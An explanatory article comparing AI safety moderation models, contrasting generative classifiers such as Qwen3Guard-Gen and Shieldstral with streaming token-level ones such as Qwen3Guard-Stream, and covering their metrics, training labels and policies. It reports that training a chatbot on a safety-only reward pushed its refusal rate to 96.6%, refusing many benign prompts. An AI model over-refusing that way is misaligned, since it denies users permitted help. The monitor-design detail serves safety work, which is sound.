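# Multilingual safety moderation models: generative classifiers and token-level classifiers compared

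## What moderation models do and how they are scored

A moderation model, or guard model, labels text passing between a user and a large language model as safe or harmful. It is usually a language model itself, often smaller than the model it moderates. The guard model only supplies the label, and the application around it determines whether to refuse the request, cut off the answer, or pass the case to a person.

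Moderation models do two tasks. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) defines prompt moderation as deciding whether a user's request is unsafe, and response moderation as deciding whether the answer is unsafe given that request. A request and its answer can get different labels. *Shieldstral* (2026), which presents a small moderation model of that name, includes a training example in which a user asks "How can I make a weapon at home?" and the assistant replies "I can't help with that request." A strict prompt moderator would flag the question, but a response moderator should not flag the reply, which is harmless. A safe request can also get an unsafe answer. In an example from *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023), a user asks how to buy a tiger in America, and the model suggests stealing one from a zoo.

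Response moderation still needs the prompt as context. Lenin, Sangameswaran and Preetham S point out in *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) that whether "Sure, here is the recipe" is harmful depends on what the user asked for. How much to block at the prompt is partly a judgment call, and the Qwen team at Alibaba suspects in its *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) that public test sets apply different standards. Some allow borderline prompts on the assumption that the model will answer safely. Others require those prompts to be blocked, even where the answer would have been safe.

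In 2023 the obvious tools for the job were services for moderating online content, such as the Perspective API and OpenAI's moderation service. Inan and colleagues objected that none of them separated the user's side of a conversation from the model's, and that each enforced one fixed policy. They fine-tuned Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on part of a set of 13,997 labelled prompts and responses, and released the result as Llama Guard. *WildGuard* (2024) added a third judgement, whether a response is a refusal, and Google's *ShieldGemma* (2024) offered models of 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. In 2025 PolyGuard extended open moderation models to 17 languages, and Qwen3Guard claimed support for 119 languages and dialects. One line of work in 2026 lets an operator write the policy in plain language when using the model, as in Shieldstral and the NVIDIA model that Singh, Doshi and colleagues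 describe in *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026). Llama Guard had partly allowed this, since its list of harm categories was part of its input. Another line of work, which includes *NExT-Guard* (2026), *Predict, Don't React* (2026) and Lenin and colleagues, aims to judge an answer before it is complete. Training sets also grew, to 1.19 million samples for Qwen3Guard's generative form and 54.1 million for Shieldstral.

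### Tokens, hidden states and streaming

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Chatbots, and the moderation models that share their foundations, usually use a causal transformer, a network in which the computation at each token can use earlier tokens but not later ones. At each position, the network produces a hidden state, a list of numbers that encodes the text up to that point. To generate text, the model passes the latest hidden state through a final layer that scores every token in its vocabulary. The software then picks one token, appends it to the text, and repeats the process.

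The hidden state at token 50 is the same whether the text stops there or continues for another 150 tokens. One pass over a 200-token response therefore produces 200 hidden states, one for each prefix (the text from the start of the response up to a given token). A small layer that turns a hidden state into a harm score can then score all 200 prefixes from that single pass.

Language models generate answers one token at a time, and most chat applications stream them, showing each token to the user as it arrives. Streaming is a problem for a moderation model that needs the complete answer before it can give a verdict. Lenin and colleagues explain that the application must either stream the answer anyway and risk the user reading harmful text before the verdict, or hold the answer back until the verdict and lose the speed of streaming.

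### Two choices behind one contrast

The contrast between "generative" and "token-level" moderation models conflates two design choices: how the model outputs its verdict and how much of the text it has processed when it does so.

A generative classifier writes its verdict as text. Llama Guard, for example, writes "safe" or "unsafe" on the first line and, if the verdict is "unsafe", lists the codes of the violated categories on the second. A model can instead use a classification head, a small trained layer that maps a hidden state directly to label probabilities. The language model beneath the head is called the backbone.

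The gap between a written verdict and a head is narrower than the names suggest. "Safe" and "unsafe" are single tokens for Llama Guard, so an operator can read the probability of the first output token as a score. ShieldGemma works in much the same way: *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) describes its output as a probability that comes from the scores for "Yes" and "No", with a cut-off at 0.5. *Shieldstral* gives the formula explicitly. If z_yes and z_no are the final layer's raw scores for the two words, the safety score is

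s = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no))

The score s is the logistic function of z_yes − z_no. In a standard transformer the final layer is linear, so a two-label linear head could compute the same score from the same hidden state. A generative classifier differs in that its output weights come from a model already trained to use the words "yes" and "no", and it can keep generating text after the first word to name a category or give a reason.

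The word "generative" also has an older statistical sense. The model in *Safety Reconstructed* is generative in that sense because it estimates how likely the whole text is given each label, safe or unsafe. Llama Guard is discriminative by that standard because it predicts the label directly, even though it does so by generating a word.

*SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the second choice, how much the model reads, as a list of the positions in a response of T tokens at which an application calls the model. A model that waits for the complete response has the list (T), and a token-level classifier has the list (1, 2, …, T). Schedules in between are also possible. The paper's own model, SentGuard, runs at the end of each sentence.

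The kind of verdict a moderation model gives does not determine when it gives it. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) introduces ResponseGuard, a small head on a 2-billion-parameter backbone. The same head can judge a finished answer once, or judge the answer so far at every sentence boundary.

Moderation models either write a label as text or assign it with a classifier layer, and either kind can be built to judge complete or unfinished text. Qwen3Guard has a generative version, Qwen3Guard-Gen, which writes its label after reading the complete text, and a token-level classifier, Qwen3Guard-Stream, which can judge unfinished text. SentGuard is a language model fine-tuned to write a short structured annotation of a response that may be unfinished, giving the risk level, harm categories and a final verdict. *Enhancing LLM Safety Through a Theoretical Minimax Game Lens*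 (Deng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) presents DuoGuard, which replaces the last layer of a 0.5-billion-parameter language model with a classifier over 12 kinds of harm and reads the complete text.

| | Reads the whole text | Reads a prefix |
|---|---|---|
| **Writes its verdict as text** | Qwen3Guard-Gen | SentGuard |
| **Uses a classification head** | DuoGuard | Qwen3Guard-Stream |

The two Qwen3Guard forms differ in both their heads and how much of the response they see when judging it. If their accuracy on responses differs, the comparison alone cannot show whether the head, the missing context, or both are responsible. Prompts allow a cleaner comparison. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, the token-level form has a separate head for prompts, trained only at the final token of the user's message. Both forms therefore see the complete prompt, and the main remaining architectural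 difference is how they produce the verdict. Their training procedures also differ, so the comparison is still not perfectly controlled.

The lightweight part of a token-level classifier is its head. In HaloGuard 2.0, from Lenin and colleagues, the head is a single linear layer with 2 × 1,024 weights on a backbone of 0.8 billion parameters, or about one weight in 400,000. The backbone does nearly all of the computation. The token-level Qwen3Guard-Stream and the generative Qwen3Guard-Gen both have backbones of 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters, so replacing one with the other at the same size saves almost no memory. Any time saved comes from not writing out a verdict and not rereading the earlier part of a response at each check. DuoGuard is small because Deng and colleagues chose a small backbone. The one exception is designs such as ShieldHead, which need no second backbone because they put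 the head on the chatbot's own hidden states. The drawback, as *Predict, Don't React* notes, is that the head then depends on that particular chatbot's internal representations.

### Precision, recall and their limits

Most evaluations run a moderation model on texts that already carry a safe or harmful label and count the agreements. Take 1,000 responses, 100 of them harmful, and a model that flags 110. Suppose 80 of those flags are right and 30 fall on safe responses. The model has missed 20 harmful responses and correctly left 870 safe ones alone. The standard measures are then:

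- Precision, the share of flags that are right: 80 / 110 = 72.7%.
- Recall, the share of harmful items that the model flags: 80 / 100 = 80%.
- F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2PR / (P + R): 76.2%.
- False positive rate, the share of safe items that the model wrongly flags: 30 / 900 = 3.3%.

Plain accuracy would be 95%, but a model that never flags anything would still get 90%. F1 avoids this problem because it ignores the 870 harmless cases that the model correctly left unflagged.

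However, F1 depends partly on the share of harmful text in the test set. Suppose the same model, with the same recall and false positive rate, classifies 1,000 responses of which only 10 are harmful. It catches 8 harmful responses and wrongly flags about 33 safe ones, so precision drops to roughly 20% and F1 to 31%. F1 scores from test sets with different shares of harmful text are therefore not comparable. For an operator whose traffic is mostly harmless, the false positive rate is often more useful.

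A test set with a lot of harmful text distorts F1 in the other direction. If half the items are harmful, flagging everything gives a precision of 50%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 66.7%. The Qwen team's in-house set of politically sensitive Chinese responses has this balance, with 2,019 harmful items out of 4,038. The seven earlier moderation models in the team's comparison scored between 17.5 and 46.5 on it. Flagging every response would have scored higher than all seven, which suggests that most of those models missed what the team counts as harmful.

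The labels in a test set reflect somebody's policy on what counts as harmful. On English prompts, the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives WildGuard an F1 of 89.4 and Llama Guard 3 an F1 of 71.5 on a test set called Aegis. On OpenAI's moderation set, Llama Guard 3 scores higher, with 79.5 to WildGuard's 72.1. Aegis has stricter labels, which suit WildGuard, while OpenAI's are more permissive. A gap of a few points between two moderation models on one test set may therefore reflect a difference in policy as much as a difference in skill. Averaging over many test sets helps somewhat, provided they aren't all strict or all permissive.

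When a model outputs a score, its results also depend on the threshold for flagging content. Raising the threshold produces fewer flags, which usually improves precision but can lower recall. Two models with equally informative scores can have different F1 values because their developers chose different thresholds.

A token-level classifier can raise a false alarm at every token, whereas a model that judges only the whole response has one chance to do so. If each token of a safe 200-token response had an independent 0.1% chance of triggering a flag, the response would have an 18% chance of a false alarm. Scores at neighbouring tokens are correlated, so the real effect should be smaller. To capture these false alarms, Yu and colleagues report a streaming false positive rate, which is the share of safe responses that a model flags at one or more prefixes. A rate based only on the verdict on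 the finished text would miss cases where a model stops a harmless answer halfway through.

F1 also doesn't measure how early a model flags harmful content. To score a streaming model on an ordinary test set, Lenin and colleagues count a response as flagged if the model's decision rule fires anywhere in it. A model that fires on the last token of a harmful answer, after the rest has appeared on the user's screen, therefore gets the same credit as one that fires at the onset, the point where the content first becomes harmful.

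## The case for generative classifiers that read the whole text

A model that waits for the complete answer can flag harmful text only once the answer is finished. Its supporters accept this delay because harm often depends on the whole exchange. In an annotated example from the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, a user asks, "How do I give myself carbon monoxide poisoning?" The first sentence of the answer lists sources of the gas and could have come from a home safety leaflet. The next two describe ways of causing the poisoning, and the last recommends good ventilation. A model that reads the complete answer can consider all four sentences together with the question.

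The other argument is that generative classifiers can follow a written policy. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), a traditional classifier is never given the safety policy it enforces. Developers train it on thousands of labelled examples, and it infers the policy from what the unsafe ones have in common, so they have to retrain it if the policy changes. A model that follows written instructions can instead take the policy as part of its input. It can also name the kind of harm and record whether the chatbot refused. *RSafe* (2025) adds that a model that reasons through a case in writing depends less on similar training examples and can analyse new kinds of misuse.

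Waiting for the complete text gives a classifier context it needs, and taking instructions lets it apply a written policy. Qwen3Guard-Gen does both, although its policy is less flexible than its written instructions suggest.

### How Qwen3Guard-Gen works

The Qwen team started from its instruction-tuned Qwen3 models, which already follow written requests, and fine-tuned them on moderation tasks with the correct output attached. Each input contains:

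- the task, which is to assess only the last user message or only the last response
- one-sentence definitions of the labels "safe", "unsafe" and "controversial"
- a list of harm categories
- for responses, a definition of refusal
- the conversation
- the required output format

The model writes two lines for a prompt and three for a response. The first line is the safety label, the second lists the harm categories, and the third records whether the response is a refusal. In an example on Qwen's model card for the 4-billion-parameter version, the user asks how to make a bomb, the assistant declines, and the model outputs "Safety: Safe", "Categories: None" and "Refusal: Yes".

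The instruction leaves out most of what a written policy would contain. It names the categories without defining them, and it defines "unsafe" as containing prohibited content. The category definitions are in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*. "Politically sensitive topics", for example, covers deliberate falsehoods about government actions, historical events or public figures. The model has to learn those boundaries from labelled examples, as a traditional classifier would. The Qwen team lists the lack of a mechanism for adapting to different policies among the model's limitations.

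The refusal line shows whether an answer is safe because the chatbot declined or is both safe and useful. On two English test sets, XSTest and WildGuardTest, the 4-billion-parameter model detects refusals with F1 scores of 94.6 and 90.2, slightly above WildGuard's 93.3 and 88.6. The 4-billion-parameter model finds over 98% of refusals on both sets, but its precision on WildGuardTest is lower, at 83.3%, so about one in six responses it marks as refusals are not refusals.

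This distinction mattered when the Qwen team used Qwen3Guard-Gen to train the 4-billion-parameter chatbot Qwen3-4B with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model towards outputs that earn a high reward. When the reward depended only on safety, training raised the chatbot's refusal rate from 12.9% to 96.6% with its reasoning mode off. The test set had 2,000 harmful prompts and 210 benign ones, so if that rate covers the whole set, the chatbot refused well over half of the benign prompts.

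The team then added a reward for helpfulness and a penalty for refusals. The refusal rate fell to 5.3%, and WildGuard still labelled 98.1% of the answers safe, up from 64.7% before training. A larger Qwen model, used as a second judge, labelled 86.5% safe, up from 47.5%. A late verdict is not a problem in this setting, because no user is waiting for the answers.

### Training data and labels

Qwen3Guard-Gen's 1.19 million training samples are about 41% prompts and 59% responses. Some have human labels, and others are synthetic. To produce prompts, the Qwen team divided its policy into fine-grained categories, collected seed prompts for each, and had language models write more. To keep the results varied, the team told the models to include certain keywords, such as "TNT" and "black powder" for explosives.

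The team also paired unsafe prompts with safe ones of the same form, such as "How to make a bomb" with "How to make a cake". Without such pairs, a model could learn to treat "how to make" as a sign of danger, since the phrase is common in harmful requests.

Harmful responses were harder to get because chatbots with safety training rarely write them, so the team used Qwen2.5-72B-Base, a base model without that training. The team also collected responses from reasoning models, which write long, informal reasoning before they answer. An operator may want to moderate that reasoning too.

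Several versions of Qwen then labelled the unlabelled samples, and the team combined their outputs by a vote, using a small set of human labels as a reference. The resulting safety labels reached an F1 above 0.9 on a human-labelled validation set. For the harm category and the refusal label, the team took the most common output. A vote removes many of the errors that models make independently, but it can't remove errors they share. These models all came from one family, so they could well share errors, and the report includes no comparison with labels from another family.

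### The controversial label

Operators and test sets have different standards for borderline text, but a model with only two labels has to label it either safe or unsafe. Qwen3Guard has a third label, "controversial", for text whose harmfulness depends on context or policy. Operators can treat this text as unsafe by using strict mode or as safe by using loose mode.

Few of the original samples had this label, so the team created more in four steps:

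1. Split the training data into two halves, A and B.
2. Train two models on A with different proportions of safe and unsafe examples, so that one is stricter than the other.
3. Run both models on B, and mark the text as controversial wherever they disagree.
4. Train another strict and loose pair on B, and use it to label A.

The split matters because a model tends to reproduce the labels of its training examples, so its verdicts on them would reveal little about which ones are borderline.

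The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* contradicts itself about the second step. It first describes a preliminary experiment in which doubling the share of safe examples made the model more permissive, so that borderline text moved from unsafe to safe. It then states that the strict model, which tends to predict "unsafe", was trained with extra safe examples, and the loose model with extra unsafe ones. The first account is the expected one, since a model trained on more safe text usually predicts "safe" more often, so the later passage may have the two ratios reversed. The method works either way, provided that one model is stricter, but anyone reproducing it would need to check which ratio has which effect.

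The procedure also doesn't quite measure what the label is supposed to mean, because it finds text whose verdict changes when the training mix changes. Some of that text will be a matter of policy, such as a question about drugs that one operator would allow and another would block, but some may just be hard for the models to understand. The team then used a larger model, Qwen3-32B, as a teacher to correct noisy labels, which raised average F1 by 0.5 to 1.1 points.

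The team tested the third label by training the 4-billion-parameter model with and without it, before the corrections from the teacher. The F1 scores on five of the seven English prompt sets were:

| Test set | Without the label | Strict mode | Loose mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 71.1 | 66.2 | 80.9 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 70.2 | 67.9 | 80.2 |
| Aegis | 86.1 | 90.9 | 75.3 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 86.6 | 86.0 | 81.3 |
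| WildGuardTest | 87.7 | 88.5 | 84.5 |

The right mode helps a lot on some datasets. Loose mode adds almost 10 points on ToxicChat, a collection of real user queries to a chatbot, and strict mode adds nearly 5 on Aegis. Loose mode is the wrong choice for Aegis, where it scores almost 11 points below the model without the label.

Across all seven prompt sets, the model averages 85.8 without the label, and 85.6 in strict mode and 85.1 in loose mode with it. Picking the better mode for each set raises the average to 89.4, so the whole gain on prompts comes from the choice of mode. On responses, strict mode alone raises the score by about one point, from 82.2 to 83.1.

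An operator can reasonably choose a mode because it knows its own policy. Choosing one after seeing the scores is harder to justify when comparing models. The Qwen team's headline averages use whichever mode scored higher on each test set, an advantage the competing models did not have. On English prompts, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard-Gen has a headline average of 90.0. In either fixed mode it averages about 86, slightly below the 87.0 of PolyGuard's 7-billion-parameter model. Its lead on English responses doesn't depend on switching modes, since strict mode alone averages 83.6, compared with 79.9 for WildGuard, the best earlier model.

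The ablation also omits an obvious alternative, which is to make a two-label model stricter or looser by moving the threshold on its score. The Qwen team describes ShieldGemma as handling conflicting policies this way. But the team compared the third label with a fixed two-label output, so we can't tell from the results whether the third label works better than a movable threshold.

### Policies supplied at run time

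Strict and loose modes give an operator two settings for one policy, but many operators need a different policy. Mistral AI's *Introducing Shieldstral* gives the example of content that is fine for a cybersecurity research tool but harmful on a mental-health platform.

OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in October 2025 in two sizes, with 20 billion and 120 billion parameters. The model takes a policy and a piece of content as input, and writes out its reasoning followed by a decision. The policy can cover topics beyond the usual safety ones. OpenAI suggests that a gaming forum could use the model to find posts about cheating, or a review site could use it to find reviews that look fake. The model follows the approach of Safety Reasoner, an internal tool that OpenAI trained by rewarding verdicts that matched those of human experts.

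OpenAI tested its two gpt-oss-safeguard models by supplying several policies at once and counting an item as correct only if the verdict was right under every policy. *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports scores of 46.3% for the larger model and 43.6% for the smaller. The general-purpose models they were trained from scored about 32%, and OpenAI's much larger gpt-5-thinking scored 43.2%. These scores look low partly because the measure is strict. With eight policies and independent errors, a model that was right 90% of the time on each policy would score only 43%. The gain of more than 11 points over the original models is better evidence that the training worked than the scores themselves.

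An operator with enough labelled data can lose accuracy by choosing a flexible model. OpenAI reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. The operator also has to write a policy that the model can apply, and OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* includes advice on the policy's wording and length. Operators draft rules instead of labelling examples, and rules are much faster to revise.

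A model may not follow a new policy placed in its input. *SingGuard* (2026), from Ant Group, attributes this to a shortcut: models trained under a fixed policy learn to associate certain kinds of content with certain labels, and continue to do so when the rules change. Ant Group's remedy is to train on the same content under different policies. The label changes from unsafe to safe if the policy adds an exemption that covers the content, and from safe to unsafe if a rule expands to include it.

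On a test with changing rules, SingGuard scored 74.2% accuracy in its slowest mode, which checks the rules one by one, compared with 64.7% for the general-purpose model Qwen3-VL-8B. The improvement is clear, but SingGuard still got about a quarter of the items wrong.

#### Shieldstral and the adaptability test

Shieldstral uses a narrower form of policy. The operator supplies some context, such as how strict to be, and a single yes-or-no question about the content. The model's one-token output gives the yes/no score described earlier, with a default threshold of 0.5.

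Mistral's main training idea was to ask different questions about the same text. One training example encourages someone to set a house on fire while people are asleep inside. The correct answer is "yes" to a question about physical violence and "no" to a question about a similar category. A model that only detects harm in general would get the second question wrong. About 4.4 million of the 54.1 million training samples are synthetic examples of this kind. Another language model made them by rewriting safe text so that it violated one category but not a similar one.

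Those samples account for much of Shieldstral's ability to follow unfamiliar categories. On a validation set with new categories, training on public data alone gave an F1 of 61.1%, and adding the synthetic samples raised it to 84.4%. The *Shieldstral* paper presents the first figure as evidence that public data already lets the model generalise. That seems generous, because flagging every item would have given an F1 of roughly 77%. This estimate is based on the base model's result: it never flagged anything and was right 37.8% of the time, so about 62% of the items must have been violations. The model trained on public data alone was right in 90.8% of the cases it flagged, but it missed more than half of the violations.

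For the final adaptability test, Mistral wrote a separate list of 52 narrow harm categories and used different language models to produce the examples. Each test pair has one question and two harmful texts. In one pair, the question is whether the text describes deliberate physical harm. One text does, and the other describes a kidnapping. gpt-oss-safeguard-20B had the highest F1, 94.1%, and Shieldstral scored 91.3%. The Decoder's *Mistral's open model Shieldstral matches much larger safety models* reports a score of 91.8% for NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety, which has 4 billion parameters.

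These are good scores for policies that the models may not have seen before, but ten of the test's 12 broad classes of harm have a rough counterpart in Shieldstral's training data. The test therefore mostly measures whether a model can apply new boundaries between known harms, rather than a less familiar rule, such as one about cheating in video games. Mistral also built the test with the contrastive method it used for training, which may favour its own model.

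Models with flexible policies don't seem to perform worse on ordinary test sets. Shieldstral and gpt-oss-safeguard-20B both average 84.9% across Mistral's text benchmarks, and The Decoder reports 84.0% for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard-Gen, whose policy is fixed. Mistral averaged Qwen3Guard's strict and loose scores, which is less favourable to the model than the Qwen team's method of using the better mode each time. The 0.9-point gap is too small to show that either approach is more accurate.

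#### Whether written reasoning helps

The two models that beat Shieldstral on the adaptability test both wrote out their reasoning before answering. gpt-oss-safeguard-20B also has nearly seven times as many parameters as Shieldstral and had a policy prompt written for each category. Its 2.8-point lead could come from any of these differences.

Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety allows a more direct comparison, because an operator can turn its reasoning on or off. It accepts a free-form policy or a custom list of categories, and uses a default list of 24 harms if the operator supplies neither. Singh and colleagues tested both modes on nine sets of custom rules, and the average F1 was 0.85 in each. Reasoning raised the score on a games scenario from 0.72 to 0.83, but lowered it on a film scenario from 0.86 to 0.73. They therefore present reasoning as an aid to audits and policy review, and don't recommend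 it as a default for better scores.

Reasoning may still help in training. *Safety Through Reasoning* (2025), an earlier NVIDIA study, found that guard models trained to reason could compete with others using far fewer training examples. That would help an operator with an unusual policy and little labelled data.

A written explanation is also easier to check than a score alone, although it may be inaccurate. OpenAI warns that gpt-oss-safeguard's reasoning can include invented content, such as wording that doesn't match the policy it was given, so reviewers who rely on the explanation should compare it with the policy.

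### What waiting and writing cost

Waiting for the complete prompt adds little delay, because the user has finished writing before the chatbot starts to answer. Classification can also be quick. Singh and colleagues found that Nemotron took an average of 33 milliseconds to produce its complete output on text with a custom policy, with reasoning off and one request at a time on an NVIDIA H100 processor.

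Even a one-token verdict on a response comes too late for an application that streams the response to the user. Running the model repeatedly on the unfinished response would catch harm sooner, but each call processes the earlier text again and so takes more computation as the response gets longer.

Reasoning delays the verdict because the model has to write its explanation first. *SingGuard* therefore includes a fast mode. Ant Group argues that a direct judgement is reliable enough for most routine cases and that long reasoning often adds little accuracy there.

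Asking one question at a time has the drawback of requiring more calls to the model. To apply the moderation policy of the social network Bluesky with Shieldstral, *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) made ten calls for each post, one for each harm label, and included the full policy in every call. Qwen3Guard-Gen can list several categories in one output, but only categories it learned in training.

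OpenAI recommends gpt-oss-safeguard where speed matters less than good, explainable labels. In its own products, OpenAI uses smaller classifiers to choose which content Safety Reasoner should examine, and sometimes runs Safety Reasoner in the background while the user continues. Even so, safety reasoning has used as much as 16% of total computing in some launches.

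## The case for token-level classifiers that judge text as it is written

A chatbot that writes 50 tokens a second needs 20 seconds for a 1,000-token answer. If the answer turns harmful after five seconds, a moderation model that checks only the complete text can flag it at least 15 seconds after the harmful part began to appear. Holding the answer back until it has been checked would leave the user with an empty screen for at least 20 seconds. Supporters of token-level classifiers conclude that the check has to run while the chatbot is writing.

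Screening the prompt doesn't remove the need to check the response as it is written, because a harmless prompt can lead to a harmful answer. Lenin and colleagues give the example of a question about how toxic a pesticide is, where the answer turns into instructions for synthesis several paragraphs in.

An operator could instead run an ordinary complete-text model on the unfinished answer at intervals. Besides requiring extra computation, this uses a model that has only learned from finished texts, as *From Judgment to Interference* (Li, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) points out. Li and colleagues put a classification head on the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 and trained it on complete responses. When they ran it on every prefix, its macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for harmful and benign responses, fell from 98.2 to 87.8. The added errors were mainly safe answers flagged as harmful, with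 precision on harmful responses falling from 97.7% to 78.9% while recall stayed above 98%. Li and colleagues had expected such a model to stop harmful answers late. The same backbone scored 97.9 on prefixes after training on labels for individual tokens.

A prefix can also be ambiguous because the rest of the text is still unwritten. Lenin and colleagues note that "To synthesise this compound, you would first need" could begin a refusal, a textbook overview or a usable procedure. Flagging the text at this point may cut off a legitimate answer, but waiting until the meaning is certain may let the procedure through.

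### How Qwen3Guard-Stream works

When a user sends a prompt, the application passes it to the chatbot and to Qwen3Guard-Stream at the same time. The guard model labels the prompt, and the application decides whether to continue. If it continues, it forwards each token of the answer to the guard model as the chatbot produces it. The guard model returns a severity (safe, controversial or unsafe) and a harm category for each token.

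The Qwen team built the model from a Qwen3 backbone with two heads on the final layer, one for prompts and one for responses. Both start from the hidden state h at the current token:

| Step | Prompt head | Response head |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare the hidden state | x_q = LayerNorm(W_q-pre h) | x_r = LayerNorm(W_r-pre h) |
| Score the severity | y_q-risk = Softmax(W_q-risk x_q) | y_r-risk = Softmax(W_r-risk x_r) |
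| Score the category | y_q-cat = Softmax(W_q-cat x_q) | y_r-cat = Softmax(W_r-cat x_r) |

Each W is a grid of weights learned in training. The first multiplication turns the hidden state into a new list of numbers, which LayerNorm rescales to a standard range. The next grid turns that list into one score per severity level, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The last line does the same for the categories. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* prints the response head's category formula with the prompt head's symbols, but it lists W_r-cat among the weights, so those symbols are almost certainly a misprint.

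Softmax makes the category probabilities sum to one, so a token-level classifier normally assigns one category per token, while Qwen3Guard-Gen can list several in one verdict. But the token-level scores are ready as soon as the backbone has processed the token.

#### What the training rewards

Both heads train on cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct label. The loss is about 0.11 when that probability is 0.9 and about 2.3 when it is 0.1.

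For prompts, the team computes the loss only at the marker that ends the user's turn:

L_q = L_q-risk + L_q-cat

For responses, it computes the loss at every one of the T tokens and takes the average:

L_r = (1/T) Σ (L_r-risk(t) + L_r-cat(t)), summed over t = 1 to T

Both category loss terms apply only where the correct severity is unsafe or controversial, because safe text has no correct harm category for the model to learn.

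Averaging the loss over all tokens gives every position the same weight, including those around the onset of harm. If a 400-token response turns harmful at token 200, a model that recognises the harm ten tokens late assigns the wrong severity at only 2.5% of positions. Earlier detection still lowers the loss, but by much less than classifying the long stretches before and after the onset correctly.

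### How the Qwen team labelled individual tokens

A loss at every token requires a label at every token. People often disagree about the exact token at which a text becomes harmful, so the Qwen team derived these labels from the ones it already had for complete responses. For each response labelled unsafe or controversial, the procedure is:

1. Cut the response after each token in turn, to get all its prefixes.
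2. Have a varied group of language models write several continuations, or rollouts, of each prefix.
3. Run Qwen3Guard-Gen on each completed response. The prefix passes this test if at least 85% of the results are unsafe or controversial.
4. Ask a larger model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, whether the prefix is harmful as it stands, without guessing what comes next.
5. Treat the first token whose prefix passes both tests as the onset. That token and all later ones get the label of the complete response, and the earlier ones count as safe.

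The team chose the 85% threshold because it agreed well with human labels in pilot experiments.

An invented example shows what each test contributes. A user asks how to get into a neighbour's flat, and the chatbot replies: "Sure, I can help. Forcing a window is burglary, and you could go to prison. If you still want to get in, force the back one while he is at work." Suppose the models write 20 rollouts from each prefix, with these results:

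| Response up to and including | Harmful rollouts | Prefix on its own | Token label |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sure, I can help." | 18 of 20 (90%) | Safe | Safe |
| "Forcing a window" | 11 of 20 (55%) | Unsafe | Safe |
| "you could go to prison." | 6 of 20 (30%) | Safe | Safe |
| "force the back one" | 19 of 20 (95%) | Unsafe | Unsafe |

With rollouts alone, the onset would fall at "Sure, I can help," because most continuations of a yes to that question are harmful, although the user has learned nothing yet. A model trained on such labels would learn to stop answers that merely sound cooperative. The Qwen team added the second test to prevent this, because some language models will produce harmful continuations from almost any opening.

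The larger model alone would place the onset at "Forcing a window", which looks like the start of an instruction. But nearly half of the likely continuations in the rollouts are harmless, and the sentence turns out to be a warning. The two tests first agree at "force the back one".

Labelling everything after the onset as harmful also means that each token's label describes the whole prefix, as its hidden state does. In the carbon monoxide answer described earlier, the closing advice about ventilation would count as unsafe because harmful instructions come before it.

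#### What the token-level model inherits

Qwen3Guard-Stream learns much of its policy from Qwen3Guard-Gen, which classifies the rollouts as harmful or not. If Qwen3Guard-Gen often misses a kind of harm, too few rollouts will count as harmful, and the labeled onset of harm will be late or missing. If it is too strict about a topic, the labeled onset may be early, unless the larger model classifies the text differently.

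The larger model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, is not a fully independent check either, because it also helped label the original training data and could repeat errors it made there when it judges the prefixes.

The procedure needs no human to mark individual tokens, but it uses a lot of computation. The *Technical Report* doesn't give the number of rollouts per prefix. With ten, a 300-token response would need 3,000 continuations, and Qwen3Guard-Gen would have to judge each one. The Qwen team argues that the procedure labels tokens more accurately than earlier sentence-based approximations, but it didn't train a second model on sentence-based labels for comparison.

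### Labels from parts of speech

Li and colleagues used one of those approximations to make FineHarm, a set of about 29,000 prompts and responses. They had first tried comparing the word probabilities of a safety-trained model with those of its uncensored counterpart, and then asking a strong model to pick out the harmful words. When they inspected the labels, neither method had given sensible ones.

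A rule based on grammar determines whether each word is labeled harmful or benign. A language model first labels each sentence of a response, and software tags each word's part of speech. The rule then labels content words in harmful sentences, such as nouns, verbs and adjectives, as harmful. It labels function words, such as prepositions, and every word in a benign sentence as benign. About a third of the words in harmful responses get a harmful label.

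These labels differ in meaning from Qwen's. In FineHarm, a preposition is labelled benign even in the middle of dangerous instructions, and so is a harmless sentence that follows them. The correct score therefore rises and falls within a response. The rule also labels every content word in a harmful sentence as harmful, even those unrelated to the harm. Li and colleagues acknowledge that it can't capture all the ways meaning and context make a text harmful.

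#### The Streaming Content Monitor

The model they trained on FineHarm, the Streaming Content Monitor, has a token scorer, which runs at every position, and a holistic scorer, which judges the response from its last token. The holistic scorer exists only during training. Its purpose is to give the backbone some sense of how unfinished responses are likely to end. The total loss is

L = α L_tok + (1 − α) L_hol + β L_logic

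where α and β set the balance between the three terms. L_tok and L_hol are ordinary classification losses for the two scorers. L_logic penalises a particular contradiction, in which the holistic scorer calls a response harmful but the token scorer finds no harmful token. If c_hol is the holistic score and c_tok is the highest token score, then

L_logic = −log(1 − c_hol (1 − c_tok))

When the holistic score c_hol is 0.9 and the token score c_tok is 0.2, the loss is 1.27. Raising c_tok to 0.9 cuts it to 0.09. A high token score in a response with a low holistic score adds almost nothing to this loss, so the ordinary token loss has to discourage false alarms on safe responses.

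Removing the logic term lowered macro F1 by 0.9 points for the 0.5-billion-parameter monitor, 5.4 points for the 1.5-billion one and 1.3 points for the 7-billion one. The drop shows no clear trend with model size.

All three versions scored above 95 in macro F1, and they detected harmful responses after 18% of the tokens on average. The monitor stops harmful responses at different points and has to read safe ones to the end, so it can't classify every response from its first 18%. The percentage is also measured from the start of the response, so it doesn't show how much harmful text came before the stop.

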